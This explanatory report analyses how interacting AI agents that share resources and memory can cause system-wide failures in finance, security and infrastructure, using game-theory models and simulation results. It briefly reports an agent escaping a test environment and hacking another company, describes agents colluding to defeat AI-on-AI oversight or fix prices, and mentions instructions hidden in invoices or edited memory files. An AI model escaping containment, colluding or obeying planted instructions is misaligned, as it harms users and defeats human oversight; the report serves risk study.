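# Risks of multi-agent AI systems that share resources and keep memory in finance, security and critical infrastructure

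## Shared resources, lasting memory and system-wide errors

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. Companies build some of these systems on purpose, by splitting a job among several agents. Others form by accident, when agents that different people set up for different jobs end up using the same files, market or power line. Even if every agent does its own task acceptably, the group can drain a reserve, start a bank run or copy one mistake into everybody's records. The risk is largest where three conditions meet: the agents draw on a limited resource, they keep a memory that can change their goals, and a system-wide error would do serious damage. Finance, computer security and critical infrastructure (power grids, telephone networks, cloud services) are the obvious places to look for all three.

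### Agents and the links between them

A large language model is a program that learned from a vast amount of text to produce more text. On its own it can only give answers. An agent is such a model plus software that turns its answers into actions and feeds the results back in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. For example, a company's cash-management agent reads the account balances, works out that some of the money could earn interest overnight, orders the transfer through the bank's interface, reads the confirmation and plans its next move. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

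Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent's behaviour comes to depend on another's, including a file system that both agents read and write. Prices can also be links. If one trading agent sells and the price falls, a second agent at another firm may react to the lower price without knowing who caused the drop. Similarly, when a coding agent renames a function, every agent that later opens the same code has to work with the new name.

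Anyone who looks for multi-agent systems by looking for agents that talk to each other will therefore miss many of them. Testing overlooks them too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

### Stocks and capacities

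A shared resource is something limited that several agents use, so one agent's use leaves less for the others. Its two forms fail in different ways.

A stock resource shrinks with use and may regrow. If the stock holds S at the start of a period, g grows back, and the agents take out h₁, h₂ and so on, the next period starts with S + g − (h₁ + h₂ + …). Each withdrawal carries over into every later period, so a group can slowly ruin a stock without any agent ever doing anything alarming.

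A capacity resource limits total use at each moment, regardless of past use. If the agents use u₁, u₂ and so on at a given moment, the sum must stay at or below the capacity C, so the timing of use matters. A hundred agents that each charge a fleet of vehicles may do no harm if they spread the charging over the night, but may overload the local line if they all charge when electricity is cheapest.

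| Domain | Stock resource | Capacity resource |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | A bank's liquid funds | Payments a settlement system can process per second |
| Security | Storage set aside for activity logs | Analysts' time for reviewing alerts |
| Infrastructure | Energy held in a grid battery | Power a transmission line can carry |

The analysts' time is also a shared resource, though it is easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues count it as a risk factor when agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. Each agent that stops to ask for approval, as a careful designer would want, leaves less attention for the other agents' requests, so twenty well-behaved agents can overwhelm one reviewer.

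### Where memory sits, and how a goal changes

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it retains nothing between sessions unless the surrounding software stores it. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores during one task or session and reads in a later one, usually as text in files or a database.

The effect of a false memory entry depends largely on which agents can read it. In an agent's private memory, it misleads that agent first. In shared memory, such as a common task list or knowledge base, it can mislead every agent that reads it. The environment also serves as a memory, although nobody set it up as one. Agents infer what to do next from traces of earlier actions, such as open orders in a market, switch positions in a network, half-finished code and calendar bookings. These traces remain even if an operator wipes every memory file after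 something goes wrong.

Reid and colleagues describe how such records become unreliable. One agent puts a false output into the shared environment, another treats it as real, and others adapt to that treatment until the whole system takes the falsehood to be true. Agents can also adapt to one another's reading of a task until the whole group follows an interpretation the principal never intended, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

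This matters because an agent's working goal is usually a piece of text too, and text can change. Goal revision is any change in the goal an agent works towards. Suppose that the treasurer told the cash-management agent to keep thirty days of expenses in the bank and to earn interest on the rest. That goal could change in four ways:

- The principal authorises a change. The treasurer lowers the floor to twenty days.
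- The agent's own summary changes it. After some weeks the record is too long to read in one go, the agent condenses it, and the summary keeps "earn interest" but drops the thirty-day floor. The next session starts from the summary.
- The agent adopts a goal from another agent. A purchasing agent writes "free up cash for suppliers" on a shared task list and the cash agent treats the line as an order. Agents that receive requests tend to assume that somebody has sanctioned them, according to Reid and colleagues.
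- Someone tampers with it. An outsider hides an instruction in an invoice, or edits the memory file.

The receiving agent may be unable to distinguish another agent's stray request from one planted by an attacker, since both arrive as text. The distinction still matters because an attacker, unlike a careless purchasing agent, will adapt to a defence. Goal drift is unauthorised revision of an agent's goals that builds up gradually over a long run, and its most likely source is repeated summaries.

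Two problems are easy to confuse with goal revision. First, an agent can misread its goal from the start, in which case nothing has changed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, writes in its final guidance of October 2026 that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways" (quoted in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). Second, an agent can behave differently under the same goal because someone gave it a new tool. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the guidance on actions and capabilities that change over time as agents gain tools or receive new prompts.

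### Errors that reach the whole system

A systemic error harms the whole system, not only the agent that made it. For example, a trading agent's error is systemic if its selling sets off more selling until nobody can trade at a sensible price, but not if it only loses its own firm's money.

Errors can become system-wide in two ways. In contagion, one agent passes an error, an instruction or a goal to another. This takes time and follows the links between agents, so in principle an operator can trace it back and stop it by cutting a link. In a common-cause error, many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, data or a rule. Cutting links does not help, because the agents did not get the error from each other. The two can also combine. Reid and colleagues note that when one agent passes a mistake to another built on the same model, the receiver is likely to share the blind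 spot and miss the mistake.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI and 57% used Google's, so many evidently used more than one supplier. The three largest cloud providers served over 80% of the firms. Firms that share a supplier won't necessarily make the same mistakes, because they run different versions with different instructions and data. But using different models may not help as much as one would hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got an answer wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would be chance if the questions offered only a few possible answers, but the result is still a reason not to treat a second model's agreement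 as independent confirmation.

Whether a systemic error turns into a disaster depends heavily on the domain, partly because agents can finish a long chain of actions before a person has read the first alert. As PYMNTS reported in *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the FSB wrote in its June 2026 draft guidance that risks from autonomous agents "can materialise at great speed", and that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or repair what agents have done. A bank may never recover a payment to a thief, and no one can recall a stolen file.

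The remaining factor is tight coupling, which means that a fault in one part of a system reaches the next with little slack to absorb it, because there is no buffer, substitute or time to wait. Generation and consumption on a power grid must stay balanced continuously. A bank that does not receive a payment due at noon may be unable to make its own at one o'clock. An agent that drafts marketing copy can be just as fast and just as wrong as one that dispatches power, but its errors usually cause embarrassment at worst.

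### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also fail together without anyone making an error in the usual sense. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good rule, but it doesn't measure how often such conflicts happen, because the researchers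 built this one in.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean that agents with partly different goals, even without hostility, reach an outcome when another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Depleting a shared resource is one such conflict. Their most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. A more worrying example is an assistant that keeps moving its user's money to whichever product is best. One saver gains a little interest this way, but if many savers' assistants move money out of the same bank, they could cause a run.

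Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, such as pricing programs keeping prices high when they should compete. It can also undermine oversight. A common safety proposal is to have one AI system check another, which fails if the two collude.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from what the agents are trying to get and which more capable agents could make worse. If they are right, a bank or grid operator can't simply wait for better models to fix those two problems.

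The scheme leaves out failures caused by incompetence or security holes. Hammond and colleagues cover these in a separate list of seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that the group has but no single agent does) and multi-agent security. Network effects include contagion and common-cause errors, while destabilising dynamics include feedback loops such as selling that causes more selling.

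### Who can step in

The options for dealing with these failures depend on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as an insurer does with its internal claims pipeline, and can change or stop the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, for example on a shared marketplace, and each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure with no central authority, so they must either verify each other or trust without verification.

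Systems are easily put in the wrong tier. A company that built its customer-service agent to talk to people may assume that it governs everything involved, but this stops being true once customers send their own agents. A company with authority over an agent may also fail to contain it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A bank may have complete control of its own agents but none over a shared resource, such as the liquidity of the market in which they trade. It is then in the first tier for its agents and, at best, in the second for the liquidity.

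### How far such systems are in use

The best-known adoption figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, its term for systems that pursue a goal through their own sequence of steps. The 52% is made up of 29% that were piloting it and 23% that were at the two more mature stages, which the survey calls "scaling" and "transforming".

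The 52% adoption figure calls for caution because participation was voluntary, the firms graded themselves, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions. The sample also contains more fintechs (young, technology-led financial firms) than traditional institutions, and fintechs have a higher adoption rate, at 57% against 45%. The 45% is probably more relevant to the stability of the financial system, though even that figure isn't weighted towards the giant banks whose failure would do the most damage.

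Surveys report lower figures when they ask about use beyond pilots. In one by the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited in the Cambridge paper, 21% of financial institutions had agents in production. Deloitte, the consultancy, also found 21% for "at least moderate" adoption in financial services, slightly below its average of 23% across industries. The questions and samples differ, so the match may be luck, but it is safer to say that a bit over a fifth of institutions have agents in serious use than to say that half do.

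Most of that use is also not directly involved in the decisions that could start a run. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey are back-office work such as process automation and software engineering. In its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board likewise describes banks as more cautious about AI in core financial decisions than in operations and risk management.

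These percentages don't apply to security teams or grid operators. The FSB draft lists cyber security among the areas where financial institutions already use AI, but doesn't specify how much of that work agents do. In infrastructure, Reid and colleagues cite a Microsoft Azure agent that responds to incidents across an organisation's computing infrastructure, and a trial by the Australian telecommunications company Telstra in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues forecast that multi-agent applications would likely extend to energy management in the near future, but neither this forecast nor Telstra's trial shows how widely operators use agents.

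The surveys also measure how many firms use agents, not how many systems of interacting agents exist. After talking to companies in insurance, finance and online retail, among others, Reid and colleagues concluded that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents by design. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents for parts of one job. The researchers also noticed that agents working for different people in the same organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Such a multi-agent system can form without anyone deciding to build it, and an inventory of approved AI projects wouldn't list it.

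## What mathematical models predict

Nobody can count the multi-agent systems that form by accident, so part of the case for worrying about them rests on theory. A mathematical model can show that ordinary behaviour leads to a bad joint outcome under stated assumptions, and which number would have to change to prevent it. It can't predict how often agents will overload a power line or cause a bank to fail. Five models, all small enough to work through by hand, cover overloads, drained reserves, runs, collusion and shared errors. Economists devised most of them to describe people rather than machines.

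### Overloading a capacity resource

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If they all expect a quiet night, for example, they all go and the bar is crowded.

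Suppose that N agents each want one unit of a resource per round, and that the resource can supply C units. The simplest sensible rule is for each agent to request a unit with probability C/N, independently of the others, so that average demand equals capacity. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this rule as a baseline for judging language-model agents, which often did worse.

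When three agents share a resource with room for one, each independently requests it with probability 1/3. The probability of no requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the probability of exactly one is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the probability of an overload. With four agents and room for two, each agent requests with probability 1/2. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, four have three requests and one has four, so the probability of an overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

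Agents whose average demand exactly matches the capacity still overload it more than a quarter of the time. If the four agents each lower their chance of requesting to 1/4, the chance of overload falls to about 5%, but average demand falls to one unit against a capacity of two. Mori and Johnson therefore treat C/N as a reference point, not as the safest possible rule.

Agents that pursue their own reward won't settle on C/N either. In the usual scoring of the game, an agent wins by requesting when there is room or by holding back when there isn't. Suppose again that there are three agents and room for one, and that two of them follow the baseline of requesting one third of the time. If the third agent requests, it wins when both others hold back, a chance of 4/9. If it holds back, it wins only when both others request, a chance of 1/9. Requesting more often therefore improves its chance of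 winning, and this remains true until all three agents request half the time. The chance of overload is then 50%.

All of this assumes that the agents decide independently, which is doubtful for agents built on the same model. Let p be each agent's chance of requesting, A the total number of requests, and c the correlation between any two agents' decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always decide alike). The variance of A, which measures how widely demand swings around its average, is

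Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c].

The part before the bracket is the variance of N independent decisions. The bracket grows with the number of agents, so even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance in a large group. Suppose that 100 agents share 60 units and each requests one unit per round with probability 1/2. Average demand is 50. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is 5, and demand exceeds 60 in only about 2% of rounds. With c = 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9 and the standard deviation rises to 16.5. Demand then exceeds 60 in roughly one round in four, using a bell-curve approximation. Testing any single agent would not reveal the correlation, because each agent still requests a unit half the time.

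When average demand equals capacity, correlation can make overloads either more or less frequent, although Mori and Johnson argue that it makes them more frequent. If all N agents act as one, they overload a resource of capacity C whenever they request it, which happens with probability C/N. For four agents and two units, this probability is 50%, up from 31.25% when the agents act independently, but for 100 agents and ten units it is 10%, down from about 42%. The average excess grows in both cases. In the larger group, it rises from about 1.2 requests per round to 9, because each overload, though rarer, consists of 100 requests for ten units. A website may recover quickly from a brief overload of that size, but a power line that carries ten times its rated load will not.

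Variety among the agents is the natural defence. Arthur gave each person in his simulation several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their own rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60 without any coordination. Zambrano (2004) showed analytically why this result looks like the game's equilibria, in which people choose at random with suitable odds. Arthur left open what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all pick the same rule, because they would also have the same attendance record, and the bar would be either full or empty every week.

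Copies of one language model that read a shared log come close to that case. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that agents crowded onto a server after receiving the same correct news that it was working again, while another server had spare capacity.

Partial variety among agents also limits swings in demand. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gauges how far demand can swing by summing the squares of the sizes of the blocs in which agents move. Seven agents moving together give 7² = 49, two blocs of three and one lone agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, and seven independent agents give 7. Johnson argues that the harm depends on whether the blocs fit within the resource's capacity. For example, a bloc of three is harmless if the resource has room for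 four agents but overloads it if there is room for only two.

The model resets to the same capacity every round. *AI-Farol* (2026) notes that most extensions of the game also treat the venue as a fixed limit rather than a participant that adapts. In practice, a cloud provider can raise its prices or add servers when demand jumps, but agents that fail to get a unit usually try again, which can turn one overload into several.

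### Draining a stock

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) takes the usual rule for how a stock regrows from the study of fisheries and applies it to a simulated energy reserve that four electricity users share. If S is the reserve's level, K its capacity and r its growth rate, the reserve gains rS(1 − S/K) per round. The gain is small when the reserve is nearly empty, because little is left to grow from, and when it is nearly full. The gain peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full.

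For K = 100 and r = 0.4, the reserve replaces at most 10 units per round, when it holds 50 units. In this example, four agents start at that level and each draw 3 units per round, or 12 in total.

| Rounds completed | Level | Regrowth in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 34.4 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 7.3 |
| 13 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

The reserve loses only 2 units in the first round, but regrowth shrinks as the level falls, so each loss is larger than the last. In round 14 the reserve can no longer supply 12 units. Every agent receives its full draw until then, so an alarm that goes off when an agent runs short would come far too late.

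If the agents cut their total draw from 12 to 9 after seven rounds, the reserve begins to recover, because regrowth is still slightly above 9. One round later, regrowth has dropped to 8.6, and the same cut only slows the decline.

One careful agent can't do much alone. If it gives up half a unit, the total draw only falls from 12 to 11.5. To bring the total down to 10, it would have to give up two of its three units, and the other three agents would share the benefit without giving up anything.

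*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made this logic famous with the example of herdsmen on a common pasture. A herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If the animal earns him b and does damage d, which n herdsmen share equally, he profits from adding it whenever b is greater than d/n. If b is also less than d, he profits but the group as a whole loses. Hardin concluded that letting everyone use a commons freely ruins them all.

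Economists make this precise by comparing two ways of using the resource. Under open access, each user decides for itself and ignores its effect on the others. Under a social planner, an imaginary single decision-maker sets everyone's use to maximise the group's total benefit. Both calculations need a discount factor, γ, the weight on a benefit one round from now relative to the same benefit today. At γ = 0.95, a unit of electricity ten rounds from now counts as 0.60 of a unit today, and at γ = 0.90 it counts as 0.35.

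Suppose the reserve in the example is almost empty, so that a unit left in it grows to about 1.4 units by the next round. A planner with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 values those 1.4 units at 1.33 today and leaves the unit in the reserve. A user with the same γ who expects to get only a quarter of what remains values them at 0.33 and takes the unit now. Even without rivals, a planner impatient enough to have a γ below about 0.71 would also take the last unit.

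Self-interested users don't always ruin the reserve they share. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how open access affects the reserve in their model when demand is 1.2 times peak regrowth, the same ratio as in the example above. At γ = 0.90 the reserve was on average 58% below the level of greatest regrowth, but at γ = 0.95 it never fell below that level, even though each user counted only its own benefit.

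Part of the reason is probably that no user could request more than it needed, which made hoarding impossible, and that the penalty for switching off some equipment was only half the penalty for running short. The calculation covers only simple, constant policies and gives an approximate equilibrium, so its patience threshold can't be assumed to hold for other resources. Language-model agents in the same environment drained the reserve, much as impatient users would.

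Hardin's herdsmen also never talk to each other or make rules. He later narrowed his claim, and Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* predicts inevitable ruin only for an "unmanaged commons". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons that their users do manage. Her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that isolated, anonymous people overharvest in laboratory experiments but do so less when they can communicate, although game theory predicts that talk without commitment changes nothing. She adds that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always protect such resources better than users do.

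Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise the conditions under which communities sustain a commons: monitoring, graduated sanctions (mild at first, harsher for repeat offenders) and governance at several levels. Agents that can't see one another's withdrawals or exchange messages have none of these unless somebody builds them.

The regrowth rule is the part of this model that applies least well to AI agents. Fish multiply from the fish that are left, but a grid battery doesn't charge more slowly because it is nearly empty, and storage for security logs doesn't regrow until someone clears it. With a constant inflow of 10 units per round and a draw of 12, a stock of 50 would last 25 rounds, and cutting the draw to 9 at any point before then would let the stock recover. The agents would still have a sharing problem, but they would have more time to fix it and wouldn't face a point of no return.

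### Runs

A bank lets depositors withdraw on demand but keeps most of their money in loans that take years to pay off. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how this arrangement lets a run destroy a sound bank.

Suppose ten depositors each have 1 in a bank. The bank holds 3 in cash and seven assets, each worth 1.1 at maturity or 0.6 if sold early. Anyone who withdraws early gets 1, as long as the bank can pay, and those who stay share what is left at maturity. If three depositors withdraw, the cash covers them and the other seven share 7 × 1.1 = 7.7, or 1.10 each. A fourth withdrawal forces the bank to sell 1.67 assets to raise 1. The remaining 5.33 assets will be worth 5.87 at maturity, which gives each of the six who stayed 0.98.

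| Depositors who leave | Assets sold early | Payment to each one who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 6.67 | 0.12 |
| 8 | all 7 | nothing; the bank can't pay the eighth in full |

A depositor does better by staying if they expect no more than three others to leave, and by leaving if they expect four or more to leave. Either expectation comes true if everybody holds it, so the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing their decision alone. The depositors receive 10.7 in total if everyone stays and 7.2 if everyone leaves.

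The bank can fail by becoming insolvent or by running out of money, and the two can happen at different times. At first it is solvent because it owes 10 and has cash and assets that will be worth 10.7. After the fourth withdrawal it owes 6 and will have only 5.87, so it is insolvent, although it can still pay anyone who asks. It runs out of money only at the eighth withdrawal. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) applies both tests to a simulated bank and checks for insolvency at the end of every round. Under such a rule, the bank in the example could close after four withdrawals even though it had paid in full everyone who asked.

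The tipping point depends heavily on the price of an early sale. If the assets sold for 0.9 instead of 0.6, then after six withdrawals staying would still pay slightly more than leaving, and leaving would pay more only after the seventh. So anything that lets a bank raise cash without selling assets at a low price makes a run harder to start.

Real runs can move very fast. Fu and colleagues cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors requested more than $40 billion in a single day. Savers' AI assistants could start such a run even if they assessed the bank's loans correctly. Each only has to expect the others to withdraw. If an assistant has reason to think the others run on the same model, its own conclusion that it should withdraw is evidence that they will conclude the same.

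The model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur or what sets off a run. It leaves out deposit insurance and emergency loans from a central bank, which governments introduced largely because of runs. It also assumes that everyone decides once, at the same time, whereas Fu and colleagues' language-model depositors decide over twelve rounds and see the bank's accounts one round late. Most of the banks in the study's baseline setup failed.

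### Repeated play and memory

In a single round, a self-interested agent has little reason to conserve a shared resource. If the same agents meet again and can recall what happened, restraint may benefit them, because each can respond if another takes too much. The same conditions may also sustain price-fixing.

Suppose two sellers set prices every round, and each values earnings in the next round at γ times the same earnings now. If both keep prices high, each earns 5 per round. A seller that undercuts the other takes the whole market and earns 10 in that round, but the rival then charges low prices forever, so both earn 0 in every later round. Keeping prices high forever is worth 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 10. The sellers therefore keep prices high if 5/(1 − γ) is at least 10, which requires γ to be at least 0.5. This collusion is tacit because the sellers don't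 have to communicate or agree to anything.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. If n sellers split a profit of 10 equally each period, each needs a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n to keep colluding, or 0.8 for five sellers and 0.9 for ten. Slow detection also makes collusion harder, which helps buyers. If a seller who undercuts can collect the full 10 twice before the rival notices, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

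Automation helps sellers keep prices high by speeding up detection and raising the discount factor γ. A program that checks rivals' prices every minute will detect an undercut almost immediately. Frequent price changes push γ towards 1 because less time passes between rounds. A firm that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. However, the agent's γ depends on the horizon in its instructions or training. If a firm scores its pricing agent on today's sales alone, the agent's γ is effectively 0, however patient the shareholders are.

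The threat of low prices also requires memory, if only of whether anyone has undercut. An agent that keeps no memory and sees no record of earlier rounds can't base its price on them, so it can't punish an undercutter and high prices don't last.

The same reasoning applies to the shared reserve. Each of the four agents could draw 2.5 units as long as the others do the same, and take as much as possible once anyone draws more. If the agents give enough weight to later rounds, this threat can keep the reserve at 50. Results known as folk theorems show more generally that when the future matters enough to the players, the prospect of later consequences can sustain mutually beneficial behaviour that would otherwise break down. The behaviour need only benefit the players, so the mechanism that sustains a well-run commons can also sustain a cartel, whose customers pay higher prices.

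Persistent memory can be useful as well as hazardous. An operator who wipes agents' memories to prevent collusion may also destroy their ability to share a battery. The wipe might also fail to prevent collusion, because a public price history and the level of a reserve both remain afterwards.

Folk theorems are much better at showing what is possible than at predicting what will happen. In the example, low prices forever are also an equilibrium for any γ, and many outcomes in between can be equilibria too. The theory doesn't explain how sellers would find the profitable equilibrium without talking. It also assumes that sellers don't know which round is the last. If both know, threats have no force in that round, so both undercut. That removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the first. Experiments are needed to find out how often pricing algorithms learn to collude.

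### One error in many agents

Agents can fail together even if they don't react to each other. Suppose that twenty agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and that the operator's reserves can cover three failures. The average is 0.2 failures a day whether the agents fail independently or all at once. But the chance of four or more failures in a day, which would exceed the reserves, rises from about 0.004% (one day in 64 years) if the agents fail independently to 1% (one day in a hundred) if all twenty always fail together.

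In practice, the risk is likely to be partly shared. The last column below assumes that a tenth of the risk is shared. Each day there is a 0.1% chance of an event that takes down every agent, such as a faulty model update. Otherwise, each agent has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own.

| Failures the reserves can cover | Chance of more, independent | Chance of more, all together | Chance of more, a tenth shared |
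|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 1% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 1% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 1% | 0.10% |

With reserves for three failures, a group of agents that shares a tenth of its risk is about 24 times as likely to exceed the reserves as a fully independent group. With reserves for six, independent agents would practically never exceed them, but the partly shared group would still have a 0.1% chance of doing so, because the common event makes all twenty agents fail.

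Identical agents can be the safer choice, as the top row shows. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, for example because any agent could leak the same master password, twenty independent agents create twenty separate chances of disaster. Diversity reduces the risk only where the system can absorb a few failures, as a bank with capital or a grid with spare generation can.

The arithmetic leaves out contagion and treats all failures as equally serious. More importantly, it assumes a value for the shared part of the risk. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal that value, because each agent fails 1% of the time in every column. The shared wrong answers in the evaluation that Reid and colleagues cite suggest that the shared part isn't negligible, but how often agents agree on test questions doesn't measure how often they fail together in operation. To estimate that, an operator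 would have to run the agents on the same difficult inputs and record how many fail at once.

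## Experiments in which agents share a limited resource

The mathematical models assume that agents follow a simple rule or calculate their own advantage. Language models do neither reliably, so researchers have observed their behavior in simulations of fisheries, batteries and crowded bars.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test. A group of language-model agents shares a stock that regrows, such as the fish in a lake, and each agent decides every round how much to take. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource from running out, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. Those models are old now, so the pass rate matters less than the design, which several later experiments borrowed.

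### An energy reserve under scarcity

GovSim showed that groups often fail, but not how scarce a resource has to be before they do. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for that point with the simulated energy reserve described earlier. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are 11 kWh short every night. They can draw on the shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30 kWh, the level at which it regrows fastest. Each user can also switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, and has to buy expensive power from the public grid to cover any remaining shortage.

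The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. It warned that heavy use of the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone, but it didn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents saw the reserve's level and expected inflow. They couldn't exchange messages or see one another's withdrawals, and they didn't know the run would end after 24 rounds.

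The main comparison changed only how fast the reserve regrew. For each model, the table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over ten runs.

| Peak regrowth per round | Demand ÷ peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
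| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger shortfall than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied the reserve, on average between the 14th and the 20th round. The prompt was the same throughout, so it can't have made the agents drain the reserve regardless of conditions. Slow regrowth didn't cause the shortfalls either, because they grew to between 63% and 72% when the researchers sped up regrowth and raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2.

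In the first twelve rounds at the higher scarcity level, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth (1.04 for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini). Their needs were 1.2 times peak regrowth, so on average they asked for roughly what they needed and left the shortage for later. Requests can exceed 1.2 because a user that puts its daytime surplus into the shared reserve has to draw more at night. Requests therefore overstate the net drain.

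The agents could have avoided the depletion with small cuts in use. At the higher scarcity level, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh a night. The four users could have closed that gap if each had switched off slightly less than 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could spare. A social-planner calculation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirms that the depletion was avoidable under the full rules of the simulation. With a discount factor of 0.95, it finds a single policy that sustains the reserve if all four users follow it.

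Selfishness alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the reserve also lasts in the open-access calculation at a discount factor of 0.95. The agents' shortfalls resemble those of self-interested users with a discount factor of about 0.90 to 0.92. This resemblance doesn't show how the agents reasoned, because they could have caused the same decline by misunderstanding regrowth or failing to coordinate. A better forecast would help an operator fix the misunderstanding, but not necessarily the failure to coordinate.

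Because the users depleted the reserve, they had to buy between 17 and 40 kWh from the grid, almost all of it in the second half of the run. This was 6% to 15% of the 264 kWh they needed beyond their own generation. The cost was modest, but the runs ended soon after the reserve ran out. An empty reserve regrows only if users put energy back in, and no group restored it, so a longer run would probably have cost them much more.

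### Competing for capacity

Mori and Johnson used the El Farol game to test how agents share a resource with limited capacity. Their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds and involved 154 agents in groups of three or four. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in the last five to ten rounds.

When four agents shared two units of a resource, groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the rate would have been 31.25%.

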